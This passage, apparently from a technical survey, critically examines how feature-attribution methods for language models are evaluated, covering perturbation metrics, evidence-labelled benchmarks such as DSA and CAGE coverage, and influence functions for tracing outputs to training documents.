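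In the bridge example, removing the repairs sentence changes the prediction by a Hellinger distance of 0.57, and removing the opening sentence changes it by 0.21. Suppose a blank input changes it by 0.70. A method that scores the repairs sentence 1 and the opening sentence 0 then has a Soft-NC of 0.57/0.70 = 0.81 and a Soft-NS of (0.70 − 0.21)/0.70 = 0.70.

With this change, the metrics no longer depend on the target. Like KL divergence, the Hellinger distance counts any change as damage, even one that makes "1947" more likely, so the metrics would test a map for "1931" exactly as they test one for "1947". Under Nguyen's rule, they suit attributions of the whole prediction better than attributions of one token. They also suit HETA, whose KL term doesn't depend on the target either.

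### How the average score sets the amount of text that survives

Huang and Chan noticed that these metrics perturb the input more for some methods than for others. In the version they describe, which keeps or erases whole tokens, the expected number of tokens kept in the Soft-NS test is the sum of the scores. In a 36-token prompt, a method whose scores add up to one keeps one token on average, while a method whose scores average 0.5 keeps 18. The second method may do better only because the model receives more of the prompt.

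These measurements used IMDb film reviews and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Value Zeroing, listed in the table, sets one token's internal representation to zero at a time and measures the effect.

| Method | Expected words kept | Soft-NS | Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| Input times gradient | 19 | 0.086 | 0.006 |
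| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |

Random scores beat every established method on Soft-NS, which is strong evidence of the bias. The evidence is weaker for Soft-NC, where random scores cause the most words to be erased but achieve only an ordinary result.

The correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each input and method so that the average reaches a fixed target $\pi$:

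$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi.$$

Suppose one method gives two tokens scores of 0.64 and 0.16, and another gives them 0.8 and 0.4. To reach a target average of $\pi = 0.6$, we raise the first method's scores to the power $\alpha = 0.5$, which gives 0.8 and 0.4. The second method's scores already average 0.6. Both methods are now tested with the same damage to the input, as they should be, since they rank the tokens the same way. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve. A score of exactly zero stays zero whatever the power, so the correction can't raise the average to a high target when a method gives zero to most tokens.

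The table gives averages over five datasets, two of sentiment classification and one each of yes/no questions, story questions and biographies. Higher is better.

| Method | Soft-NS, Llama 8B | Soft-NS, Mistral 7B | Soft-NS, Llama 70B | Soft-NC, Llama 8B | Soft-NC, Mistral 7B | Soft-NC, Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.493 | 0.461 | 0.619 | 0.768 | 0.507 | 0.416 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.460 | 0.590 | 0.887 | 0.517 | 0.370 |
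| Input times gradient | 0.504 | 0.467 | 0.595 | 0.878 | 0.493 | 0.372 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.504 | 0.458 | 0.601 | 0.864 | 0.499 | 0.366 |
| Plain gradient | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.603 | 0.878 | 0.490 | 0.385 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.495 | 0.463 | 0.593 | 0.766 | 0.516 | 0.378 |
| ReAGent | 0.459 | 0.419 | – | 0.761 | 0.502 | – |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.454 | 0.593 | 0.919 | 0.520 | 0.420 |
| Random scores | 0.427 | 0.365 | 0.510 | 0.779 | 0.499 | 0.377 |

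No method clearly wins on corrected Soft-NS. DeepLIFT leads on the small Llama, two gradient methods tie for the lead on Mistral, and attention leads on the large Llama, though the margins are mostly small. Every method beats random scores.

Corrected Soft-NC is harder to trust, because random scores beat several real methods on each model. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, has the highest average on all three models. On the small Llama, this lead depends on the yes/no questions, where the values are several times larger than on the other datasets. Without the yes/no questions, Grad-ELLM averages 0.55, behind Value Zeroing and attention, which both average 0.57.

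ReAGent's low scores may not reflect a fair test. To save time, Huang and Chan limited it to 32 rounds in each of two runs, while Zhao and Shan allowed up to 3,000 rounds in each of three. Zhao and Shan's own data also complicate the earlier point that random replacement words performed poorly. Random words needed thousands of rounds, compared with a few hundred for RoBERTa's words, but they gave higher Soft-NC scores on all six models.

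Ordinary deletion and insertion gave yet another ranking of the methods. Huang and Chan recorded how often the predicted class changed, so a good method has a high deletion score and a low insertion score. On the small Llama, Value Zeroing had the best deletion score, 0.286, compared with 0.231 for random attributions. DeepLIFT had the best insertion score, 0.142, compared with 0.213 for random attributions.

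### HETA's perturbation results

Pramanik and colleagues tested HETA on three datasets that Zhao and Shan had used. LongRA prompts lead the model towards a word related to an earlier one, such as "Tokyo" after "Japan", with an irrelevant sentence in between. TellMeWhy asks why a character in a short story did something, and WikiBio asks for the continuation of a biography. For GPT-J, the results were:

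| Dataset | Metric | HETA | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongRA | Soft-NC | 10.3 | 2.05 |
| LongRA | Soft-NS | 2.31 | 0.50 |
| TellMeWhy | Soft-NC | 9.2 | 1.89 |
| TellMeWhy | Soft-NS | 2.04 | 0.36 |
| WikiBio | Soft-NC | 3.80 | 1.91 |
| WikiBio | Soft-NS | 2.20 | 0.83 |
| LongRA | AOPC, deletion | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| LongRA | AOPC, insertion | 0.51 | 0.49 |

HETA leads by a very wide margin on the soft metrics but only slightly on AOPC, where its closest competitor is GiLOT, a method based on optimal transport. The standard deviation between runs is up to 0.04, so HETA's lead of 0.01 on deletion could easily be due to chance.

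The soft scores can't be plain Soft-NS and Soft-NC. By the formula above, Soft-NS always lies between 0 and 1, but HETA's reaches 2.60 on one model, and some baselines have negative scores. Zhao and Shan's scores also fall outside this range, because they report the logarithm of the ratio of a method's score to that of random attribution, so 0 means no better than random. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) uses the same ratio without the logarithm, so 1 means no better than random.

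Pramanik and colleagues write that they follow Zhao and Shan's version of the metrics, but they don't mention the logarithm. If they used natural logarithms, a score of 10.3 means that HETA's raw Soft-NC was about 30,000 times that of random attribution, and 2.05 means about 8 times. A ratio of 30,000 is hard to believe, because erasing the whole input gives a raw Soft-NC of 1, so random attribution would have to score around 0.00003. Extreme ratios are not unique to HETA, since Zhao and Shan's scores go as high as 7.6 for one model, a ratio of about 1,900. Such ratios may be due more to a random score close to zero than to the method being tested.

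A more serious problem is that five of the nine baseline rows for GPT-J match rows in Zhao and Shan's paper in all six columns, apart from rounding. Zhao and Shan's rows are averages over six models, and four of them are for a different method from the GPT-J row they match.

| Name in the HETA paper | Name in Zhao and Shan's paper | Soft-NC on LongRA in each |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | Input times gradient | 1.42 and 1.423 |
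| Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients | 1.87 and 1.865 |
| TDD-backward | Gradient SHAP | 1.10 and 1.101 |
| Attention rollout | LIME | 0.41 and 0.412 |
| fAML | Attention rollout | 0.21 and 0.209 |

Thirty matching numbers are very unlikely to be a coincidence, so these rows aren't evidence of how ContextCite, for example, performs on GPT-J. For ReAGent, the HETA paper lists a score of 1.68 on GPT-J and LongRA, but Zhao and Shan measured 5.48. If both papers use the same scale, the gap between HETA and ReAGent is much smaller than the HETA paper reports.

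### Could the scale of the scores explain the contrast?

AOPC depends only on how a method ranks the tokens, while the soft metrics also depend on the sizes of the scores. Suppose one word determines the prediction and two methods both rank it first, one with a score of 0.1 and the other with a score of 1. If the Soft-NC test erases whole tokens, it erases that word in a tenth of the trials for the first method and in every trial for the second. The second method's Soft-NC is then about ten times as high, though both methods have the same AOPC.

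HETA's scores appear to be large. The paper's examples highlight several words with scores of at least 0.5 for a single target, which would be impossible if the scores added up to one. Dividing by the random score doesn't correct for this, because the divisor is the same for every method.

Scale probably doesn't explain all of HETA's lead, though, because a tenfold difference adds only 2.3 on a natural logarithmic scale, and HETA leads the best baseline by 8.25 on LongRA. Huang and Chan didn't include HETA in their comparison, and Pramanik and colleagues didn't use the corrected metrics, so neither study tests whether HETA still leads when inputs are damaged equally.

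The additional deletion results don't settle the matter, because they are inconsistent. Pramanik and colleagues report the area under the probability curve when the most relevant tokens are deleted first and when the least relevant are deleted first. A good method should have a smaller area in the first case, but HETA's areas are 44.0 and 40.2. These values make sense only if the curves show damage instead of probability. In that case, Integrated Gradients, with areas of 40.8 and 43.2, should have a negative gap between its curves, but the paper reports a gap of 0.35.

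### Ablations, patching and decoding settings

To find out what each part of HETA contributes, Pramanik and colleagues ran reduced versions on GPT-J:

| Version | Soft-NC | Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Full HETA | 9.78 | 2.31 |
| Curvature and KL, no gate | 4.31 | 1.84 |
| Curvature and KL, equal gate for all tokens | 3.89 | 1.76 |
| Gate only | 3.12 | 1.52 |
| Curvature only | 2.89 | 1.45 |
| KL only | 2.23 | 1.21 |

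According to the paper, these figures are averages over all the datasets. But the full method's three Soft-NC scores in the main results average 7.8, not 9.78. The ablation used 1,000 examples per dataset, several times more than Zhao and Shan did, so a different sample might explain the gap. The scores for LongRA and TellMeWhy alone average 9.75, which is much closer to 9.78.

A separate experiment on four models measured what curvature adds to the other two parts, which the table doesn't show because no row leaves out only the curvature. The experiment replaced the answer in the text with a plausible alternative and then ran a deletion test. AOPC was 0.63 for full HETA, 0.53 without curvature, 0.49 without the KL term and 0.45 without the gate. All three parts seem to help, and curvature helps least.

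The two versions without a working gate, one with no gate and one with an equal gate, had Soft-NC scores of 4.31 and 3.89. An equal gate multiplies every score in a text by the same number, so it can't change the ranking. The difference in Soft-NC could therefore be an effect of score size, the bias that Huang and Chan describe. But Pramanik and colleagues also compared each version's rankings for active and passive forms of the same sentence, and the rank correlations were 0.68 without a gate and 0.61 with an equal one. Identical rankings should give identical correlations, and this difference is larger than the stated variation between runs.

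The patching test intervenes inside the model. Pramanik and colleagues took the tokens a method ranked highest, replaced what those tokens contribute to the target's position with values from a reference run, and measured the fall in the target's log-probability. For GPT-J, the results were:

| Method | Correlation of ranking with measured effect | Fall from patching top five tokens |
|---|---|---|
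| HETA | 0.78 | 0.143 |
| Causal tracing | 0.62 | 0.105 |
| HETA without gate | 0.53 | 0.089 |
| Attention rollout | 0.49 | 0.081 |
| Plain gradient | 0.41 | 0.067 |

This is better evidence for the gate than the soft metrics offer, and the order was the same on the 70-billion-parameter Llama. But the effects are small, since a fall of 0.143 lowers the target's probability by only 13%. The result for causal tracing is also odd, because that baseline ranks tokens by the measured effects of interventions. If it used the same intervention as the test, its correlation should be close to 1. Pramanik and colleagues attribute its lower score to its lack of curvature and KL terms, but a ranking by measured effects wouldn't need them.

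The last of these experiments used 54 combinations of the settings for choosing tokens during generation, such as temperature. HETA's average scores changed by less than 1%, and those of the other methods by 2% to 5%. Pramanik and colleagues treat this as a sign of robustness. But for a fixed text and target, these settings don't affect the model's internal calculations, so they shouldn't affect a gradient or attention score. Any change must come from the model generating different text, or from noise. Some of the reported changes are also implausibly small. ContextCite's three Soft-NS scores for GPT-J average −0.09, so its reported change of 3.6% is about 0.003, yet the scores vary by up to 0.06 between runs.

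### Completeness is no substitute for a test

Some researchers prefer to choose a method for its mathematical properties, such as completeness, instead of relying on perturbation tests. The theorem mentioned earlier, which Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), shows how little such properties guarantee. It covers complete and linear methods, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values. Linear here means that if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

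The problem appears even with a single feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Model A computes $f(x) = x$. Model B's output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 2 at $x = 0.5$, then falls to 1 at $x = 1$. Both outputs change by 1 between the baseline and the input, so any complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both models. But a small increase in the feature from its input value raises A's output and lowers B's, so a user can't infer from the positive score that increasing the feature would raise the output.

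The general theorem treats the user's conclusion as a statistical test. The user may apply any rule to the attribution scores to distinguish two kinds of model behaviour near the input, such as rising and falling output. The rule's quality depends on its lowest success rate among models of each kind. Random guessing gives two rates that add up to one. If the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for neural networks of reasonable size, no rule based on complete and linear scores can guarantee a higher total.

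The theorem describes the worst case over many models, so it doesn't mean that Integrated Gradients will fail on a particular one. It also concerns small changes to the actual input that stop short of the baseline. A deletion test can move a token all the way to the baseline, and for that change the score of 1 in the example is exactly right for both models. Integrated Gradients can therefore do well in deletion tests without contradicting the theorem.

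Bilodeau and colleagues note that the plain gradient is more reliable for very small changes. At the input, it is 1 for model A and −2 for model B. For larger changes, they recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. An editor who wants to know whether a sentence caused an error would remove the sentence and rerun the model to see whether the error remains.

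*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are collinear (carry overlapping information), no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The computer-checked proof relies on the fact that equally good models can depend on different features. The result matters more for explanations that must hold after retraining than for explanations of a single output of a fixed model.

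Nguyen's deletion test on OLMoE showed that Integrated Gradients can rank tokens better than chance despite large completeness residuals. In an insertion test, the method's rankings beat random orders for 78% of targets. Both tests altered 12 positions per target and compared each ranking with five random orders. The rankings did slightly worse on targets with larger residuals, with rank correlations of −0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for insertion. Most residuals on this model are large, so the comparison can't show whether nearly complete scores would be more faithful.

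## Benchmarks with labelled evidence in the input

Researchers can test attribution methods by building inputs in which the relevant text is known in advance and measuring how much credit each method gives it. For example, if a prompt joins a paragraph about a bridge to a paragraph about cheese and asks when the bridge opened, credit given to the cheese paragraph looks like a mistake. The test works for any method that scores the input, and it doesn't require damaging the input and observing how the output changes. However, the results depend on labels that mark where the answer is written, and the model may have used something else to produce it.

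### HETA's curated dataset

Pramanik and colleagues built 2,000 such inputs from two question-answering datasets. Each input starts with a passage from a story summary in NarrativeQA, followed by a supporting passage and its question from SciQ, a collection of science questions. In their example, a woman returns to her village after a winter storm, a second sentence explains that photosynthesis occurs mainly in a plant's leaves, and the question asks where in the plant photosynthesis takes place. The science passage always contains the answer, here "leaves", and the story is only a distractor. The target is the first token of the answer.

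Two language models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking, each marked the tokens in the science passage that a reader needs to answer the question, and the benchmark uses only the tokens that both marked as labels. Their selections agreed closely, with an F1 score of 0.91. F1 combines precision, the share of selected tokens that are correct, with recall, the share of correct tokens that are selected.

Two human experts then labelled 200 of the inputs. The benchmark had a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.88 against their labels. The lower recall is expected, because a token is included only if both models select it. Errors of this size are unlikely to explain large differences between attribution methods. But the audit only compares the models' labels with the experts' labels, and doesn't test which tokens GPT-J or Llama used.

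### Dependent Sentence Attribution

The benchmark's metric is Dependent Sentence Attribution, or DSA. First, a method's scores are rescaled to add up to one over the two passages. Then

$$\mathrm{DSA} = \sum_{i \in E} a_i - \sum_{j \in D} a_j,$$

where $a_i$ is the rescaled score of token $i$, $E$ is the labelled evidence and $D$ is the whole story passage. Suppose a method puts 0.5 of its credit on the evidence, 0.2 on the rest of the science passage and 0.3 on the story. Its DSA is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2.

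The appendix gives that definition, but the main text sums over "model-selected important" tokens in each passage. If this means the tokens that the attribution method ranks highly, the score does not use the labels. If every token were selected, the same example would score 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

Neither version includes the question. A method could put 95% of its credit there, and its DSA would depend entirely on the other 5%.

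The table gives the range of DSA across four models and a token-level F1 score on the same dataset, averaged over the four. The fAML method learns a mask over the input tokens.

| Method | DSA | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| HETA | 4.25 to 5.10 | 0.81 |
| ReAGent | 3.35 to 3.78 | 0.63 |
| fAML | 2.05 to 2.30 | 0.56 |
| ContextCite | −0.18 to −0.09 | 0.55 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.41 to −0.28 | 0.49 |
| Attention rollout | −0.52 to −0.39 | 0.38 |

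### Scores above the maximum

HETA's DSA can't be 4.25. Its scores are never negative and add up to one after rescaling, so the evidence gets at most 1, the story gets at least 0, and the DSA can't exceed 1. The same limit applies to ReAGent, whose final softmax makes every score positive. Signed scores could exceed the limit. For example, 3 on the evidence and −2 on the story add up to one and give a DSA of 5, but this doesn't explain the values for the two methods at the top of the table.

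One possible explanation is that the scores were multiplied by a factor the paper doesn't mention. Dividing HETA's 4.80 for GPT-J by 10 gives 0.48, which would be a good result. Dividing it by 100 gives 0.048, which would mean that the evidence got barely more credit than the story. The size of the factor wouldn't affect the ranking, but it would change the conclusion about how well HETA isolates evidence.

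A single multiplier is also hard to reconcile with the F1 scores, because ContextCite and fAML differ by only 0.01 on F1 but by more than 2 on DSA. The two metrics measure different things, so they needn't agree exactly. Still, the negative DSA values in the table all look normal for a metric that runs from −1 to 1, while every positive value is above 2.

An earlier draft by Pramanik and colleagues has the same definition and the same numbers, so it doesn't resolve the problem. The code might, because the published paper says that the code includes scripts to reproduce every table, and the script for DSA should show how it rescales the scores.

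Other DSA figures in the paper are also doubtful. For Phi-3, a table of running times gives full HETA a score of 4.85, but the main table gives 4.25. One appendix table reports DSA as an average over LongRA, TellMeWhy and WikiBio, but the DSA formula uses a science passage, which these datasets don't have.

The ablation results are odd too. Without the gate, HETA's curvature term alone has a DSA of 2.97 and its KL term alone has 2.74, but the two combined have only 1.68. For any single input, the combined scores are a weighted average of the two sets of rescaled scores, so their DSA must lie between the two separate values. The average over many inputs can fall below both values only if the combination tends to give more weight to whichever term does worse on each input, and nothing in the formula would make it do that.

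### What a rule without a model would score

Even with the scale corrected, a method that uses no information about the model could still get a high DSA. In the photosynthesis example, the story sentence has 15 words and the science sentence has 13. Suppose three of the 13 are labelled, including "leaves". The table shows three simple rules applied to this input, first in the published order and then with the two passages swapped.

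| Rule | Story first | Science first |
|---|---|---|
| Equal credit for every word | −0.43 | −0.43 |
| Equal credit within the later passage, none elsewhere | 0.23 | −1 |
| All credit to the word that matches the answer | 1 | 1 |

A method with no preference at all gets a DSA of −0.43 here, as the first row shows, because the story is longer than the labelled evidence. A negative DSA therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a method favours the distractor. Pramanik and colleagues take the negative scores as a sign that gradient and attention methods can't isolate the tokens that matter. If the other inputs have similar proportions, Integrated Gradients and attention rollout are close to having no preference, which is still a bad result.

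In the second row's benchmark, the science passage that contains the evidence always comes between the story and the question, which gives an advantage to any method that favours recent text. This order also puts attention rollout at a disadvantage, because its credit drifts towards the start of the text. Rollout has the lowest score of any method on all four models, but we can't tell from this benchmark whether the cause is that drift or a failure to find the evidence. Putting the science passage first in half of the inputs would remove the recency advantage.

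String matching is harder to guard against. Because every science passage contains its answer, a program that searches for the answer word can get a perfect score without running a model. The distractor makes this easier, since a story about a village is unlikely to mention chloroplasts, or leaves in the relevant sense.

Another problem is that the model may not need the passages to answer. Most language models can answer a question about where photosynthesis takes place from training alone. Suppose a model gives "leaves" a probability of 0.95 with the science passage and 0.90 without it. Removing the passage lowers the log-probability by only 0.05, so the answer came almost entirely from training. DSA hides this because it rescales the credit on the two passages to add up to one, however little they contributed. If a method correctly gives both passages scores near zero, the rescaling amplifies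 whatever noise remains in those scores.

The first generated token can also be a poor target. If a chat model begins its reply with "Photosynthesis mainly takes place in", the first token repeats a word from the question. A faithful method would attribute it to the question, which DSA leaves out. Pramanik and colleagues don't describe checking that the first generated token belongs to the answer, or that the answer is right.

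### Evidence for a reader and evidence for the model

DSA measures plausibility, because GPT-4o and GPT-5, which had no access to the model under test, labelled the text a reader would need. The paper sometimes loosely calls these labels human annotations, but DSA would still measure plausibility if people had written all of them. Agreement with such labels is evidence of faithfulness only if someone shows that the model relied on the labelled text.

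Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Dependency Parsing Augmentation for Fine-Grained Attribution*, ran both kinds of test on QuoteSum and on VERI-GRAN, a similar dataset in which people labelled sentences instead of passages. The first test counted how often a method chose the labelled text. The second removed the text the method chose and measured the fall in the log-probability of the target. These results are for Qwen2-7B:

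| Method | Labelled text found, QuoteSum | Fall, QuoteSum | Labelled text found, VERI-GRAN | Fall, VERI-GRAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive gradients | 71.3% | 5.70 | 64.5% | 3.47 |
| Comparison of internal vectors | 80.4% | 5.85 | 67.1% | 3.47 |
| Attention | 79.4% | 4.08 | 70.9% | 2.39 |
| Attention with grammar | 93.3% | 6.17 | 84.6% | 3.48 |

Plain attention agreed with the human labels more often than contrastive gradients did on both datasets, but removing the text it identified did much less damage. Choosing a method by label agreement alone would therefore have favoured the less faithful one. Different targets may explain part of the reversal, because the label comparison used answers supplied with the datasets, while the removal test used answers the models wrote.

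The last method in the table did best on both tests. It parses the answer's grammar and adds the attention of related words to that of the target. In an answer stating that a company earned one million dollars in 2012 and two million in 2013, the word "one" carries little information on its own, so the method also uses "company", "earned" and "2012", in effect making the whole fact the target. On QuoteSum, its fall of 6.17 is close to the maximum of 6.41 that removing any single passage could cause.

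Another result shows that scores on these datasets depend little on the model. When Llama-2 supplied the attention weights for answers written by Qwen2, the fall on QuoteSum was 6.18, practically the same as with Qwen2's own attention. Ding and colleagues present this as flexibility, and it does help when the model that wrote an answer can't be inspected. It also suggests that any competent model will find the evidence when one passage obviously contains the answer. In such cases the plausible attribution is also the faithful one, so the benchmark is unlikely to expose a method that picks plausible evidence regardless of what the model used.

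### Arithmetic problems with inserted sentences

Other benchmarks also add irrelevant text to the input. One could similarly count the credit misplaced on LongRA's distractor sentences, but Pramanik and colleagues used that dataset for perturbation tests.

To test CAGE, Walker and Ewetz took 1,258 arithmetic word problems of at least three sentences from two existing datasets and inserted "Unrelated sentence." between the original sentences. The target is the last sentence of the model's solution, which gives the answer. Since the model works through the problem first, this benchmark, unlike HETA's dataset, tests whether a method can trace an answer back through several steps.

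Their metric, attribution coverage, is the proportion of real sentences that each receive between $0.5/G$ and $1.5/G$ of the total credit, where $G$ is the number of real sentences. Dividing the credit equally among them would give each $1/G$. For three real sentences, the range is 0.167 to 0.5.

CAGE had better coverage than direct scoring in 17 of 20 comparisons and was only very slightly worse in the other three. The average improvement was 40%. The largest improvement was with ReAGent's scores on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, where coverage rose from 0.196 to 0.458.

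However, the metric has a serious flaw, because it can give a perfect score to an attribution that credits every sentence equally. If there are $D$ inserted sentences, each sentence then has a share of $1/(G+D)$, which is at least half of $1/G$ whenever $D$ is no larger than $G$. This condition holds in the example that Walker and Ewetz show, where real and inserted sentences alternate, starting with a real one. Giving every sentence equal credit, including "Unrelated sentence.", results in a coverage of 1 in that example, compared with 0.635 for the best average in their results.

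Coverage can also be higher for the worse of two explanations. In a problem with three real sentences, one method might give them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and give the inserted sentences nothing. Only the 0.3 is within the range, so coverage is 0.33. Another method might give each real sentence 0.2 and the inserted sentences the remaining 0.4. All three real sentences are then within the range, so coverage is 1.

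CAGE's gains in coverage are hard to interpret. CAGE adds the sources of earlier steps to those of the answer, so it should credit real sentences that direct scoring missed. But it also tends to spread credit more evenly, which raises coverage even if the extra credit is misplaced. Measuring the share of credit on the inserted sentences would have separated the two effects, and that share is simpler to compute than coverage.

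Comparing coverage with the deletion test on the same problems gives another reason for caution. The table shows each method's average results over the four models. Higher is better for coverage, and lower is better for the deletion score, RISE.

| Underlying method | Coverage, direct | Coverage, CAGE | RISE, direct | RISE, CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
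| Attention × Integrated Gradients | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Sentence removal, KL divergence | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| ReAGent | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Sentence removal, log-probability | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

With direct scoring, Integrated Gradients has the best coverage of the five and nearly the worst deletion score. Removing sentences and measuring the change in log-probability gives the worst coverage but a better deletion score than Integrated Gradients. Its coverage is probably low because the answer depends on only a few prompt sentences once the model's working is fixed. The labels count every real sentence as equally necessary to the problem, whether or not the model's last step depends on it.

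### A password in irrelevant text

The password test that Zhang and colleagues used for Attention Bias Optimization avoids several of these problems. It adapts the needle-in-a-haystack test, which measures whether a model can retrieve one fact from a long text. The hidden sentence gives the password to an invented place, "Hagazin", as an invented word, "Yin", so a model can't know it from training. The researchers check that the model answers correctly before they score any attributions. They also place the sentence at depths from 10% to 90% of the text, so a method that favours early or late text gains little on the password itself.

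Under these conditions a correct answer is good evidence that the model used the hidden sentence, so agreement with the label is some evidence of faithfulness as well as plausibility. The metric is the hit ratio, the share of credit on relevant text, which includes the instructions and the question. For Mistral-7B, 72 tokens count as relevant, whatever the length of the text. The last two columns below show the average credit of a relevant token divided by that of an irrelevant one.

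| Method | Hit ratio, 1,000 tokens | Hit ratio, 10,000 tokens | Credit ratio, 1,000 tokens | Credit ratio, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal credit | 7.2% | 0.7% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gradient norm | 10.2% | 1.2% | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| AT2 | 20.4% | 5.6% | 3.3 | 8.2 |
| Attention Bias Optimization | 45.3% | 15.4% | 10.7 | 25.2 |

Attention Bias Optimization is clearly ahead, but it still assigns most of its credit to irrelevant text, even at 1,000 tokens. Zhang and colleagues' finding that errors grow with text length holds for total credit, but the opposite is true per token. Both AT2 and Attention Bias Optimization separate relevant from irrelevant tokens more sharply in the longer text, but the hit ratio falls because thousands of small errors add up. This will affect anyone who adds up scores by paragraph, though it may not affect someone who reads only the ten highest-scoring tokens.

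Their pruning experiment supports this distinction. They deleted the lowest-scoring tokens from long question-answering prompts and measured how often Qwen3-14B still answered correctly. With half of the tokens removed, accuracy was 79.6% for gradient norms and 81.7% for Attention Bias Optimization, compared with 45.5% for a baseline that gives every token the same score. So gradient norms rank tokens usefully, even though their hit ratio is close to the baseline's. They fell far behind when only 5% of the tokens remained, with 10.1% accuracy compared with 36.2% for AT2 and 51.2% for Attention Bias Optimization.

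The hit ratio counts the question as relevant, so a method could score 100% by putting all its credit on the closing words "Your answer is:" without finding the password. Reporting the hidden sentence's share separately would fix this. Like HETA's dataset, the test can also be solved by string matching, since "Yin" appears in the hidden sentence.

### What a sounder benchmark would control

Most of these faults are easy to fix. Suppose the facts concern two invented bridges. The first opened in 1931 and closed for repairs in 1947, and the second has different dates. The passages are similar in length, use the same wording and appear in random order, so neither position nor topic reveals the answer. The question asks how many years the first bridge had been open when it closed. The answer, 16, appears nowhere in the prompt, so string matching fails, and the evidence is two dates that the model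 has to combine.

Each input should then be checked on the model under test. The model must answer correctly with the evidence and fail without it, and removing the other bridge's passage should barely change the answer's probability. Different inputs will pass for different models, which makes it harder to build a single leaderboard, but a label that holds for every model describes the text rather than what a particular model uses.

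The results should show separately how much credit a method gives to the evidence, the distractor, the question and the model's own earlier words. They should also include scores for three baselines, which assign credit equally, favor recent text, or match strings. A method that can't beat these baselines has not shown that it reveals anything about the model.

Wrong answers also need labels, but annotators can't determine them by reading. If the model says that the bridge opened in 1947, one can test the repairs sentence by changing its year to 1952 and running the model again. If the answer changes to 1952, that sentence supplied the date and should be labelled, even though it is the wrong evidence for the question.

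## Tracing an output to training documents

If "1947" came from the training data and not from the prompt, the editor needs to know which documents put it there. For a training document $d$, the quantity of interest is

$$\log p_{\theta}(\text{target} \mid \text{prompt}) - \log p_{\theta_{-d}}(\text{target} \mid \text{prompt}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's actual weights and $\theta_{-d}$ for the weights after retraining without $d$. A positive difference means that the document made the target more likely.

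Directly measuring a training document's effect on an output takes at least one training run per document. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) searched C4, a corpus of 365 million web passages, and an exact answer for each passage would require 365 million runs. One run per document may not be enough, because runs on the same data with different random seeds give different weights, and this difference can hide the effect of a single document. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) used 50 seeds to measure the effect of removing each of 50 examples from a set of only 1,024, which means at least 2,500 training runs of a small GPT-2.

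### The influence function

An influence function estimates, without retraining, how removing a document from the training data would change a single trained model. The method comes from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang adapted it to deep learning in 2017.

Suppose that training has minimised the average loss $J(\theta)$ over $n$ documents, so the gradient of $J$ is zero. Removing $d$ changes the objective to $J(\theta) - \frac{1}{n}L(d,\theta)$, and the minimum moves by some small amount $\Delta$. Near the old minimum, the gradient of $J$ is approximately $H\Delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian of $J$ with respect to the weights. Setting the new gradient to zero gives

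$$H\Delta \approx \tfrac{1}{n}\, g_d, \qquad \Delta \approx \tfrac{1}{n}\, H^{-1} g_d,$$

where $g_d$ is the gradient of the document's loss. The target's loss is its negative log-probability. If $g_q$ is the gradient of that loss, the shift in the weights raises it by about $g_q^\top \Delta$. The factor $1/n$ is the same for every document, so the usual score omits it:

$$\mathcal{I}(d, q) = g_q^\top H^{-1} g_d.$$

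For example, a model with two weights might have a query gradient of (1, 1) and a diagonal Hessian with entries 4 and 0.5. The inverse Hessian is then diagonal with entries 0.25 and 2.

| Document | Gradient | Dot product with query gradient | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0.5) | 2.5 | 1.50 |
| B | (0.5, 1) | 1.5 | 2.13 |
| C | (1, −1) | 0 | −1.75 |

A has the largest dot product, mostly because of the first weight. But the loss curves steeply in that direction, which means the other documents strongly constrain that weight, so removing A would hardly change it. B acts mainly on the second weight, which the other documents barely constrain, so B has more influence. C makes the target less likely, though it looks irrelevant by dot product. With 100 training documents, removing B would raise the target's loss by about 0.021, which would lower a probability of 0.665 to 0.651.

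The target enters the formula only through $g_q$. If the editor asks about "1931" instead, $g_q$ changes, but the Hessian and the document gradients stay the same. For a target of several tokens, the analyst adds up their gradients. A foil works as it does in input attribution. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) subtract a document's influence on an incorrect sentence from its influence on the correct one. The target can also be something other than text, since *Concept Influence* (2026) defines influence on any behaviour that can be written as a differentiable function of the weights.

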